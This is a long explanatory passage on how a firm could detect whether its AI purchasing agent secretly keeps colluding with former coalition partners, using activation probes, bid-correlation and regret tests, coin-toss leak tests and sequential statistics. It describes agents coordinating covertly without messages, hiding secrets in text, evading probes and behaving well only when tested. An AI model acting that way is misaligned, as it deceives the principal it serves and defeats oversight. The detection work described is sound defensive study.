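For three of the four models in blackjack, this might do little harm, since Peak Suspicion alone reached 0.98 to 1.00. For GPT-OSS, it reached only 0.74. But even these figures use the highest of four scores, so either colluder could make a game count as suspicious, whereas the firm needs its own agent to be the one that stands out.

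Most of Mohsin and Rahman's comparisons between colluders and refusers still apply to a single agent, including the fall from 1.00 to 0.61 and the 0.73 for free choices, because they score agents individually. The recall of 0.45 doesn't carry over directly, because it was measured for an alarm that uses the highest score in the committee. Monitoring one agent gives fewer chances of detection than monitoring several colluders, but also fewer false alarms, so the firm would have to measure recall for its own alarm.

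Another method needs only the sender. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) describes probes used to recover a secret from the activations of a model trained to hide it in text. The researchers collected activations from four layers while the model wrote 1,000 texts, each with a different secret, and did the same with the original model. If a probe recovers the secret better from the trained model than from the original, that suggests training taught the model to represent the secret while writing. This works even if the defender doesn't know the code, because the probe can be trained to predict the secret directly. The researchers found detectable traces in the activations even though the codes had made the secret harder to recover from the text.

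The purchasing firm could give copies of its agent many different price limits and have them write ordinary messages about pallets. A probe would try to predict each copy's limit from its activations. The firm would repeat this with a comparison model that was never in the coalition. Both models have read the limit, so some trace of it may appear in both, and only the difference between them counts as evidence. The firm needs no help from the former partners, but it must guess which secret the agent is leaking. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that models can adapt to evade this kind of detection, although well-chosen test prompts can still expose hidden content.

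### A loyalty in the weights

Any loyalty an agent keeps to its former partners after separation must come from its notes or its weights. Notes that urge the agent to collude are much like the instructions in the experiments. If training during the coalition changed the weights, the loyalty may affect every message without appearing in the input. This resembles the fourth comparison in the table above, in which the agents got the goal of colluding from training, without being told to collude.

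For that experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of the model on replies from colluders that had followed their instructions, with the instructions removed from the training text. They trained a second version on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. They then gave both versions the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the first version voted for the collusive target 96% of the time and the second never did.

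The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, and with 0.991 on messages written before any of the colluders had argued for the target in public. This is encouraging for a firm worried about goals trained into an agent's weights, because the probe's training data included no agents with such goals.

The probes aren't yet usable as an alarm. At the old threshold, the probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the runs with honest training and 28% of those with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The researchers also can't rule out that the probes recognised a style left by the colluders' replies rather than a goal. In an experiment they cite by Boxo and colleagues, probes trained on more generic examples scored close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.57, on behaviour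 trained into the weights. A firm would therefore do better to train its probe on purchasing messages than to buy a general one.

A real loyalty might also be inactive most of the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective, encoded in a model, that favours a particular actor and activates only under a private condition. In the purchasing case, that condition might be a tender in which a former partner bids. The firm should therefore read the agent's activations during such tenders, because averaging over a week of pallet messages could dilute the signal.

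The firm can also ask its agent whether it still favours the former partners and examine the activations behind its answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests this on models trained to have hidden goals. It uses an activation oracle, an add-on that lets a model answer questions about activations without seeing the text they came from. The oracle separated false denials from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00, depending on the model. Oracles take much more compute to run than probes, and they may be less resistant to collusion with the model they examine because they share so much with it.

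For comparison, the firm could ask the agent about companies it has no reason to favour. This test depends on the agent knowing that its denial is false. An agent that believes coordinated buying serves the firm's interests may not react like a liar. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Haralambiev in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade such probes.

### Finding honest agents for comparison

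An agent that has honestly left a coalition still remembers it. A probe that distinguishes the suspected agent from a fresh copy without notes may therefore be detecting only that memory. A better comparison is an agent with the same history that no longer coordinates with its former partners.

The firm could use a simulation to create examples of honest agents that have left a coalition, since it can't pick them from its own operations without already knowing that they are honest. Six copies of an agent would run a buying coalition for a while. The firm would then separate one copy, give it new instructions and leave it a private channel through which it could continue to coordinate. Over many repetitions, the firm could read the channel and sort the separated copies by whether they kept coordinating. Both groups would have similar memories and the same new instructions, much as in the free-choice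 experiment. However, an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may behave honestly only there, and the firm would then wrongly label it as honest.

If the agent's weights changed during the coalition, the firm also needs a comparison model that received a similar amount of training on honest cooperation. Otherwise, the probe may detect only that the agent was trained. Some comparison agents should coordinate warehouse deliveries as often as the suspected agent does, because honest coordination caused the worst false alarms in Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice test.

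If the firm has no clean copy of the agent from before the coalition, it may be able to build an approximate one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how to train a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. This training covers the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not behaviour that appears only under a hidden condition, so the two models' activations diverge when a prompt triggers the hidden behaviour. The difference also grows for prompts similar in meaning to the trigger, so an auditor may find the behaviour without guessing the exact condition.

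For the purchasing firm, the harmless prompts would be mail from companies that were never in the coalition. If they included mail from former partners, the reference could learn the hidden behaviour too. But leaving that mail out also prevents the reference from learning honest habits that apply only to those partners, such as the shorthand for a particular dock. The firm should therefore also leave out mail from a few long-standing contacts outside the coalition, and check whether it causes an equally large difference.

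## Testing for coordination that needs few messages or none

Agents can act together without exchanging messages if each can work out what the others will do. The purchasing agent and its former partners may have agreed on a plan while the coalition's workspace was still open, or they may all settle on the same obvious arrangement. Their mail then contains no evidence of coordination, so the firm has to look for it in what the agents do.

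### How agents act together without a channel

If the six buyers wanted to share twelve monthly tenders without bidding against each other, they could give each firm two in about 7.5 million ways, so agents that picked one at random would almost never agree. But taking turns in alphabetical order stands out, and an agent might choose it because it expects the others to do the same. Economists call such a solution a focal point, after Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models reliably settled on focal points.

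Agents can also coordinate by tying their actions to something they all observe. Robert Aumann described such correlated strategies in 1974, using a mediator who gives each player a private recommendation, but a public fact can serve the same purpose. For example, the purchasing agent could bid only in odd-numbered tenders and a former partner only in even-numbered ones. Each would bid half the time, but they would never bid against each other. If each decided by tossing its own coin instead, they would bid against each other in about a quarter of the tenders.

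A plan agreed before separation can be more elaborate than a focal point. It may include rules for what to do when a supplier changes its prices or one of the six breaks the plan, so the agents can react to new events without contact. Erasing the agent's memory can remove such a plan but not a focal point, which the agent can find again by itself.

### When one bit is enough

A plan can also leave open a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to start dividing tenders next month, and one bit is enough to answer it. Schroeder de Witt generalizes this as the strategic confinement problem, which extends Lampson's confinement problem to agents that reason about each other. An ordinary program that leaks data doesn't select the most damaging part, but a reasoning agent can. If its partner also knows which fact matters most, they don't need to use the channel to agree on the topic. The message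 only has to contain the answer, so limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm.

Schroeder de Witt partly agrees with the objection that this is just compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, but replies that the classical limits already allow for any code. The new problem is that the agents choose what to send based on how much damage it will do.

The argument has a gap, however, because common knowledge may settle which fact matters without settling how to express it. For example, a former partner waiting to learn whether the firm will bid still has to know that a delivery on Tuesday means yes. Former partners could have agreed on this in advance, but strangers would have to guess it. The argument also concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often agents would behave this way.

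According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The purchasing firm can't rely on the first condition, because its agent is a capable language model. It can't rely on the second either, because any buying agent knows that competitors want to find out whether the firm will bid.

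Whether the third condition holds depends on how much information the secret contains. With the fixed format and error rate from the routing experiment, a week of 40 messages could reveal at most about 6.5 bits. A confidential list of 1,000 prices at ten bits each would take almost 30 years to send, so the format protects it well. But if the firm bids in half of all tenders, its decision about the next one has an entropy of only one bit, well below the weekly limit. Rare signals are even harder to block. If the agents would signal a return to the coalition in only 2% of weeks, the signal has an entropy of 0.14 bits a week, less than the 0.163 bits that a single message could reveal.

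The firm could protect such facts by restricting messages only if it closed the channel almost completely. Schroeder de Witt recommends also looking at outcomes: which joint actions the agents can still take and how much damage these could do. For example, the firm could let an employee decide which tenders to enter.

### Collusion that outlasts communication

Experiments show that communication can still affect people's behaviour after it ends. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had students play competing firms that each chose a price between 0 and 100 in every round. The firms had no production costs, and the firm with the lowest price won all 300 customers, so competition should push the price towards zero. In some phases, the firms could chat for a minute before each decision. The table shows average selling prices in markets with four firms, with six markets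 for each order of phases.

| Order of phases | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat, then no chat | 89.0 | 67.0 |
| No chat, then chat | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| No chat in either phase | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Without chat, prices averaged 67.0 in markets that had chat earlier and 6.0 in those that did not. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.055) because there were so few markets. Practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because prices stayed low in the markets that never had chat. But prices fell during the second phase, so the effect was weakening.

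In *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, Chowdhury and Crede (2020) tested whether it matters who the other firms are. Groups of three sellers with a cost of 90 chose prices between 90 and 102. They could make a non-binding agreement to charge 102 during the first ten rounds but not the next ten. In one version, the researchers regrouped the sellers with strangers when communication ended.

In the last ten rounds, the market price averaged 5.7 above cost in groups that stayed together, 2.6 in regrouped ones, and 2.1 in groups that had never been able to make agreements. Most of the effect disappeared when the sellers lost their partners. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the regrouped version knew from the start that they would change groups, and their prices were already lower in the first ten rounds.

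Individual sellers in the regrouped version also kept asking higher prices than sellers who had never made agreements, 5.2 above cost compared with 3.4. They seem to have kept trying to collude, but the lowest price in each group decided the outcome. Similarly, an agent in the purchasing case, where restraint means bidding low, could bid low against everybody out of habit. If the firm looked only at tenders with former partners, it would mistake this habit for loyalty.

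The participants were people selling goods, so the results may not apply to language models that buy them. If they do, the firm shouldn't use the first months after separation as its baseline for honest conduct. In the four-firm markets, prices during the chat were about 83 points higher than in markets that never chatted, and they fell by only 22 points when the chat ended. Chowdhury and Crede warn against the same error in estimating the damage cartels cause.

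### Testing whether bids are independent and treat rivals alike

Bajari and Ye (2003), whom Rose and colleagues cite on detecting collusion, tested bids for two properties that competition should produce. After an analyst accounts for publicly known costs, one firm's bid should not help predict another's. A firm should also react to a competitor's costs the same way, whichever firm that competitor is.

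To test the first property, the purchasing firm would estimate what each buyer should bid, given the lot size, transport costs and the buyer's needs. It would then subtract this estimate from the actual bid. The table gives invented differences for six tenders, in dollars per unit.

| Tender | Separated agent | Former partner | Stranger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
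| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| 5 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 | −2 | +1 | +1 |

The agent's differences correlate at −0.94 with the former partner's and −0.17 with the stranger's. Whenever the agent bid more than expected, the former partner bid less, and vice versa, as would happen if they took turns winning and the other submitted a weak bid to keep up appearances. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, a correlation this strong would occur less than once in 200 such sets of tenders. But the firm has five former partners to test, so the probability of finding at least one such pair by chance is about 2%.

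Testing the second property requires comparing how the agent reacts to former partners and to strangers. For example, the agent might raise its bid by $3 when a stranger that badly needs the goods enters the tender, but by only 50 cents when a former partner with the same need does. An agent that competes with both should have no reason to treat them differently.

Both tests depend on good estimates of costs and needs. If two buyers face the same rise in fuel prices, their bids will move together even if they compete, and the firm could mistake this for coordination if it leaves the rise out of its estimates. The firm also doesn't know the other buyers' stock levels. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, address a similar problem with a test for regulators that don't know the competitors' utility functions, meaning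 what the competitors are trying to maximise. Even if the estimates were perfect, agents that know the tests could choose bids that pass them.

Accounting for too many factors is also a mistake. If two agents divide tenders into odd and even numbers, the tender number fully predicts which of them will bid, so an analyst who accounts for it will find no remaining connection between them. The analyst should therefore account only for factors that would give an honest buyer a reason to change its bid.

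### Dependence and regret

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) measure the mutual information between agents' actions in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*. They report that this method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and also worked in poker. In the example with odd and even tenders, the mutual information is one bit per tender, the maximum for two yes-or-no decisions.

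Rock-paper-scissors suits this measure because honest players have no reason to make related choices, whereas honest buyers may bid alike because they respond to the same supplier prices. The measure also needs a lot of data. If two independent agents choose among five bid levels in 50 tenders, the estimate will average roughly 0.2 bits even though the true value is zero, so the firm has to compare its result with the values it gets after shuffling the bids.

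Dependence alone doesn't show whether anybody loses. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure this in tasks with a known joint goal, such as distributing software tickets among engineers. Once all agents have acted, an auditor calculates the regret of each agent $i$:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward, $x_i$ is the action it took, $x_i'$ is any action it could have taken, and $x_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The regret is zero if the agent could not have done better. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. It is positive when the members came closer, on average, to the best reward they could have achieved than the agents outside did.

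The researchers gave two agents in each group a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, a judge's rating of collusion in the messages rose by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval, −0.52 to 1.19, includes zero. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each model, 11 or more rises would occur about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

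The private channel may still change how some models act. In 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1 mini, the advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they had chosen the model for its high score in the first experiment. They also found cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often acted normally. A principal that finds a suspicious plan in the mail should therefore check whether the agents carried it out.

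Harmful coordination can also leave the overall result unchanged. In a simulated hospital network, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without reducing the joint reward. When such a coalition included the agent in charge of supplies, overall regret stayed near its normal level and the members usually did better than the other agents. A purchasing firm that checks only total spending could miss similar favouritism in how its agent assigns delivery slots.

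The firm can't calculate the coalition advantage for tenders because it doesn't know what a lot is worth to the other buyers, but it can calculate its own agent's regret. For example, if the agent bids $38 a unit for a lot worth $46 a unit to the firm, and a competitor wins with $40, a bid of $41 would have gained the firm $5 a unit. Some regret is normal, because the agent couldn't know the winning bid beforehand. It would be more suspicious if the agent's regret averaged $5 a unit when it lost to former partners and $1 when it lost to strangers.

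### Comparing former partners with strangers

Agents can behave alike, and keep prices away from the competitive level, without a secret agreement. Rose and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models set prices above that level without being told to collude. In Fonseca and Normann's two-firm markets, the price averaged 50.4 before any chat. Buying agents may also bid alike because they run on the same model, read the same market reports or need the same goods.

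The most useful comparison is between how the agent treats its former partners and how it treats matched strangers. Ideally, the strangers run on the same model, use the same data and buy similar goods from the same suppliers. They should also have dealt with the firm for about as long as the former partners have.

Perfect matches are rare, so the firm should also look at how the difference changes over time. Suppose suppliers announce the participants in advance, and the firm counts, for each group, how often its agent stays out of a tender when a member of that group takes part. The numbers are invented, and each percentage is based on 50 tenders.

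| Period | Former partners | Matched strangers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the coalition | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| During the coalition | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| After separation | 54% | 30% | 24 points |

If separation had ended the special treatment, the difference should have returned to about two points. It is still 24, so 22 points need an explanation:

$$(54-30)-(30-28)=22.$$

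Subtracting the earlier difference accounts for lasting ways in which the two groups differ, such as the former partners' greater interest in steel, but not for changes that affected only one group, such as a new factory.

The 22 points are about 1.7 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about one time in ten. If each percentage were based on 200 tenders, the same result would be 3.3 standard errors from zero, but a firm that takes part in one tender a week would need almost four years to complete each set of 200.

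Replaying old tenders is faster. The firm can give copies of its agent, along with the agent's notes, the same logged tender and change only the names of the other bidders. Since the model, data and market are identical in both versions, the name itself affects the decision if the copies stay out of the bidding more often when the list includes a former partner. This test resembles Chowdhury and Crede's regrouping, but the firm can run it alone.

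A response to the name may still reflect honest experience, such as losing many tenders to that partner. The firm can check this by inserting the name of a long-standing competitor with a similar record. The replay also misses plans that don't depend on names, like the division into odd and even tenders. The firm could find that plan by changing the tender number, but only if it suspected that the number mattered.

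### What conduct alone cannot settle

If the comparison shows that the agent competes less aggressively against its former partners, it may still be following an old plan, it may be receiving new signals, or it may have concluded that competing with them would provoke retaliation. All three can lead to the same bids.

The firm can test whether information currently reaches the former partners by making a decision that they can't predict. Before each tender, an employee tosses a coin to decide whether the firm will bid, and tells only the agent. If no information gets out, a former partner's decision to enter can't depend on the coin. The partner would then have only a 1 in 256 chance of entering exactly when the firm stays out in eight tenders in a row. If that happens, the information almost certainly reached the partner, though perhaps through an honest delivery booking. The firm misses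 about half of the tenders during the test. If the partner's decisions don't follow the coin, it may still be following the old plan or acting out of fear of retaliation.

Distinguishing these two is harder. The firm can give the same tenders to a fresh copy of the model that has the same instructions and scoring but no memory of the coalition. If the copy also avoids competing with the former partners, the agent's memories aren't needed to explain the conduct. If the copy competes with them, the memories do matter, but the firm can't tell from the bids whether they contain an agreement or just a year's experience of how the others react. Denamganaï's replay test wouldn't help, because it didn't react to a shared reward alone.

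Whether the agent is loyal to its former partners or merely cautious, the firm can address the immediate harm by taking away its control over bidding. The cause matters more for a lasting remedy. If the scoring rewards restraint, a replacement agent will probably behave the same way. A loyal agent, however, may go on favouring its former partners after the firm changes the scoring. It may also favour them in ways nobody measures, such as giving them the best delivery slots.

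Fonseca and Normann note that most jurisdictions prohibit competitors from talking about prices but treat tacit agreements very differently. The firm may therefore have enough evidence to replace its agent but no proof that the other five firms broke the law.

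## Combining the results into a judgement

Each test needs different access and has a different blind spot, so the firm will usually have to decide from several imperfect results. The table lists the tests roughly in the order the firm would use them.

| Test | Access it needs | Tie it can reveal | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the mail and trying known codes | The agent's messages | An open agreement or a familiar code | Codes that leave the text normal |
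| Comparing the mail with honest text | Messages and a sample of honest ones | A code that shifts the choice of words | Codes that keep the usual distribution |
| Matching events to messages | Messages and tender records | Signals that former partners act on | Ordinary reasons for acting alike |
| Recomputing messages from a committed seed | Weights, seeds and complete logs | A tampered host or sampler | Codes that the model itself writes |
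| Rewording some of the messages | Control over the mail | A code in the wording | Codes in the choice of content |
| Replaying prompts to the agent and an outsider | Logged prompts and the agent's model | A reaction to the exact wording of a partner's mail | Codes in the content or in shared weights; delayed action |
| Activation probe | The model's internals | A goal of colluding, even if the text looks innocent | Inactive goals; memories that resemble a goal |
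| Comparing bids against former partners and strangers | Long tender records | Joint conduct, with or without messages | The reason for the conduct |
| Deciding by coin toss whether to bid | Control over the bidding | A current leak of that decision | Old plans and other secrets |

Before the first test, the firm should copy the agent's notes and logs, and its weights if the firm has them, because a reset would destroy evidence that later tests need. The firm should also start recording tenders immediately, since comparing bids takes the longest.

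The right response to a result depends on the test. An open agreement in the mail justifies taking the agent off bidding the same day. If a program decodes the firm's highest price, the firm should change the price and check whether the decoded value changes too. A mismatch in a recomputed message points to the host or the sampler, so the firm should inspect the machine before it blames the agent. If rewording some of the mail reduces coordination, it makes sense to reword all of it from then on and use replays to find out which messages mattered. A positive replay justifies searching the agent's notes for the convention. If the agent competes less hard against former partners, an employee should take over the bidding, whatever the reason. After a clean result, the firm should run the next test in the table. An alarm from the probe is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how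 likely a secret tie was before the test.

### From an alarm to a probability

The probe trained on free choices, described in the section on activations, caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose 2,000 firms each have an agent that has left a coalition, and 100 of these agents, or 5%, still coordinate with their former partners. The probe would flag 45 of the 100, along with 19 of the 1,900 honest agents. Since 45 of the 64 alarms are real, an alarm raises the probability that an agent still coordinates from 5% to about 70%. Of the 1,936 agents without an alarm, 55 still coordinate, so a clean result lowers the probability only to 2.8%.

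Bayes' rule expresses this calculation for any prior $\pi$ (the probability before the test), recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

$$P(\text{tie}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

With a prior of 1%, the same alarm raises the probability of secret communication to only 31%. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* also reports that the probe's recall falls to 24% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The table compares the two thresholds.

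| Prior | Alarm at 1% | No alarm at 1% | Alarm at 0.1% | No alarm at 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 31% | 0.6% | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 70% | 2.8% | 93% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 92% | 12% | 98% | 16% |

The stricter threshold makes an alarm much more convincing and a clean result only slightly less convincing. But its figures are less certain, because even among the 3,894 honest episodes in the larger dataset, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means only four false alarms.

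Nobody has measured how often separated agents keep coordinating, so the firm has to estimate the prior, mainly from the facts of the case. Simulations of uninstructed collusion help little because their agents had not left a coalition. The prior should be higher if the firm still scores its agent on the price per unit, if the six agents trained together, or if an old key has turned up in the agent's notes. It should be lower if the coalition lasted only a few weeks and the firm has erased the agent's history.

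The firm should write down its prior estimate before the test and count each piece of evidence only once. If a suspicious tender prompted the test, that tender belongs in the prior and shouldn't be counted again as a result. It also helps to repeat the calculation with a low and a high prior, because if both lead to the same decision, the exact value doesn't matter.

### Why the benchmark figures may not carry over

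An error in the false-alarm rate affects the chance that an alarm is correct more than an error in recall does. The 95% interval for the probe's recall is 40% to 50%, which would change the 70% chance only to 68% or 72%. But another of the researchers' probes had false-alarm rates of 2.5% and 4% on new tasks, and those rates would lower the 70% to 49% or 37%. Recall for a single agent may also differ from the 45% measured on whole committees.

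*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found similar problems with probes that predict whether an agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

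Setting a reliable threshold takes many honest cases. According to Gao, a monitor needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent honest cases to be sure, with confidence $1-\delta$, that its false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. With 95% confidence, that means 59 cases for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. The 99 honest weeks mentioned in the section on searching messages only keep the rate at 1% on average. A firm that wants 95% confidence would need almost six years of honest weeks, or an equivalent number of realistic simulations.

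### Tests that share a cause of error

If two tests' errors are independent, the firm can multiply the strength of their evidence. Suppose that each test flags half of all coordinating agents and 5% of honest ones. An alarm is then ten times as likely from a coordinating agent as from an honest one, and a pair of alarms is 100 times as likely. If the firm initially put the probability that the agent was coordinating at 5%, two alarms would raise it to 84%.

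But both tests may react to the same harmless shorthand that an agent shares with its old contacts. If the second test flags half of the honest agents that the first one flags, 2.5% of honest agents set off both tests instead of 0.25%. Even if the tests are still independent for coordinating agents, a coordinating agent is then only ten times as likely as an honest one to set off both. The probability that the flagged agent is coordinating is 34%, the same as after a single alarm.

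Language models that judge text often share errors in this way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong about 51 pairs, although independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, $k$ judges are worth

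$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Choosing better or more varied judges may not stop their errors from being correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. If the correlation in Kohli's experiment applied to the purchasing agent's mail, three models reading it would count as only about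 1.7 independent votes.

The firm can measure the overlap by running all its tests on the same honest cases and counting how often they raise false alarms together. If it has too few cases, it can group the tests by their likely causes of error and count only the strongest result in each group. The methods that look for odd wording form one group, and the two tests that use a paraphraser form another. The coin test depends on neither wording nor a paraphraser, so it adds more to a positive result from the replay test than a second paraphrasing test would.

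Clean results can overlap too, because different tests can miss the same kind of code. Trying known codes, comparing the mail with honest text and asking a language model all miss a code that keeps the usual distribution of text, so three clean results are no better evidence than one that such a code is absent.

### Testing every week

A weekly test with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a probability of $1-0.99^{52}$, or about 41%, of raising at least one false alarm in a year. If the firm tests every message instead, forty independent messages a week at 1% each would give at least one false alarm in about one week out of three. The firm therefore has to decide whether its 1% applies to a message, a week or a year.

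Lowering the weekly rate to 0.02% would keep the yearly risk at about 1%, but by Gao's formula, certifying that threshold would take about 15,000 weeks of honest behaviour.

Sequential tests avoid this by carrying evidence over from week to week. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the firm starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each week by the likelihood ratio of the result. With the free-choice probe, an alarm multiplies the score by 0.45/0.01 = 45, and a clean week multiplies it by 0.55/0.99 ≈ 0.56. If the firm accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a tie, it decides against the agent when the score reaches 0.90/0.01 = 90 and in its favour when the score falls to 0.10/0.99 ≈ 0.10. Four consecutive clean weeks bring the score to 0.095, which ends the test in the agent's favour.

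That suits a single inspection, but the agent could start signalling in the fifth week. A firm that wants to keep watching can use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the agent is honest, whatever happened in earlier weeks. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the likelihood ratio as the simplest example. For the probe, the ratio's expected value if the agent is honest is 0.01 × 45 + 0.99 × 0.556 ≈ 1.

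The product $M_t$ of the e-values up to week $t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and has no advantage over the house. Ville's inequality says that such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich:

$$P(M_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t)\le\alpha.$$

For a risk of 1%, the threshold is 100. An invented run might look like this:

| Week | Probe result | Multiplier | Score |
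|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Clean | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Alarm | 45 | 13.9 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.56 | 7.7 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| 6 | Alarm | 45 | 193 |

The alarm in week 3 doesn't take the score past 100, but the second alarm does. The 1% risk covers the whole period of observation, however long it lasts, and the firm may check the score at any time. The monitor for recomputed messages, described in the section on restricting the agent, uses this kind of score.

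Ville's inequality is loose in this example, although *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it "quite tight" in practice. Each alarm multiplies the score by 45 and can carry it well past the threshold, so an honest agent's actual chance of ever reaching 100 is only about 0.2%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold can be enough if the firm decides in advance how long to observe, but the firm may lose the guarantee if it continues past that point.

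The guarantee also requires the assumed weekly false-alarm rate to be correct, including in weeks after an alarm. If the real rate is 4%, the expected multiplier is 2.3 instead of 1, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The same can happen if an honest agent has a lasting habit that repeatedly triggers the probe.

A long clean record can delay detection. After 52 clean weeks, the score is about $5\times10^{-14}$. An agent that started signalling then would typically need about 25 weeks to reach 100, compared with three or four weeks from a score of 1. To react faster, the firm can set the score back to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is the idea behind CUSUM, a running total that *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* includes among its ways of combining scores over time. With this reset, even an honest agent will eventually trigger an alarm, but with a threshold of 100 this takes at least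 100 weeks on average.

### What a clean record proves

If a detectable event happens with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without an event, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly $3/n$. *Missing data as data* attributes this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

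If all 52 weekly tests in a year are clean, the upper limit is about 5.8% of weeks. Messages from the same week are not independent, so treating the year's 2,080 messages as separate trials would give a limit that is too low, at 0.14%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30. It also warns that a count of zero doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search was. For the firm, the equivalent question is what share of the weeks with a signal its test catches, which is the test's recall. If recall is only 45%, the upper limit on the share of weeks with a signal rises from 5.8% to about 13%, or one week in eight. If the test can't detect a particular code, a year without detections gives no limit on how often that code is used.

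Sometimes the firm can avoid extrapolating from a sample. If former partners took part in only 16 large tenders during the year, it can replay the prompts from all 16. The test may still have missed something, but the firm doesn't have to show that its sample was representative.

### An agent that behaves well when tested

These calculations assume that the agent acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. Random timing keeps the agent from predicting tests and behaving well only during them. If the firm tests a randomly chosen share $q$ of decisions with recall $r$, it catches any given coordinated decision with probability $qr$. Under Motwani and colleagues' argument about when hiding is worthwhile, an agent facing a penalty of twenty times the gain has no reason to collude once that probability exceeds 5%. With a recall of 45%, the firm would have to test more than one decision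 in nine to exceed that threshold.

Random timing doesn't help if the agent recognises the test itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

Disguising invented scenarios has helped only a little. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a second instance of the tested model criticise each step of a scenario so that the simulator could make it more realistic. They then showed the model one transcript from the test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test transcript half the time. The criticism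 raised that share from 2% to 7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider this measure closer to an upper bound on a model's awareness of being tested, because the model is asked to compare the two transcripts.

Some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks evaluators test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A sudden secret offer from a former partner would also look contrived to the purchasing agent, so the firm will learn more from ordinary tenders.

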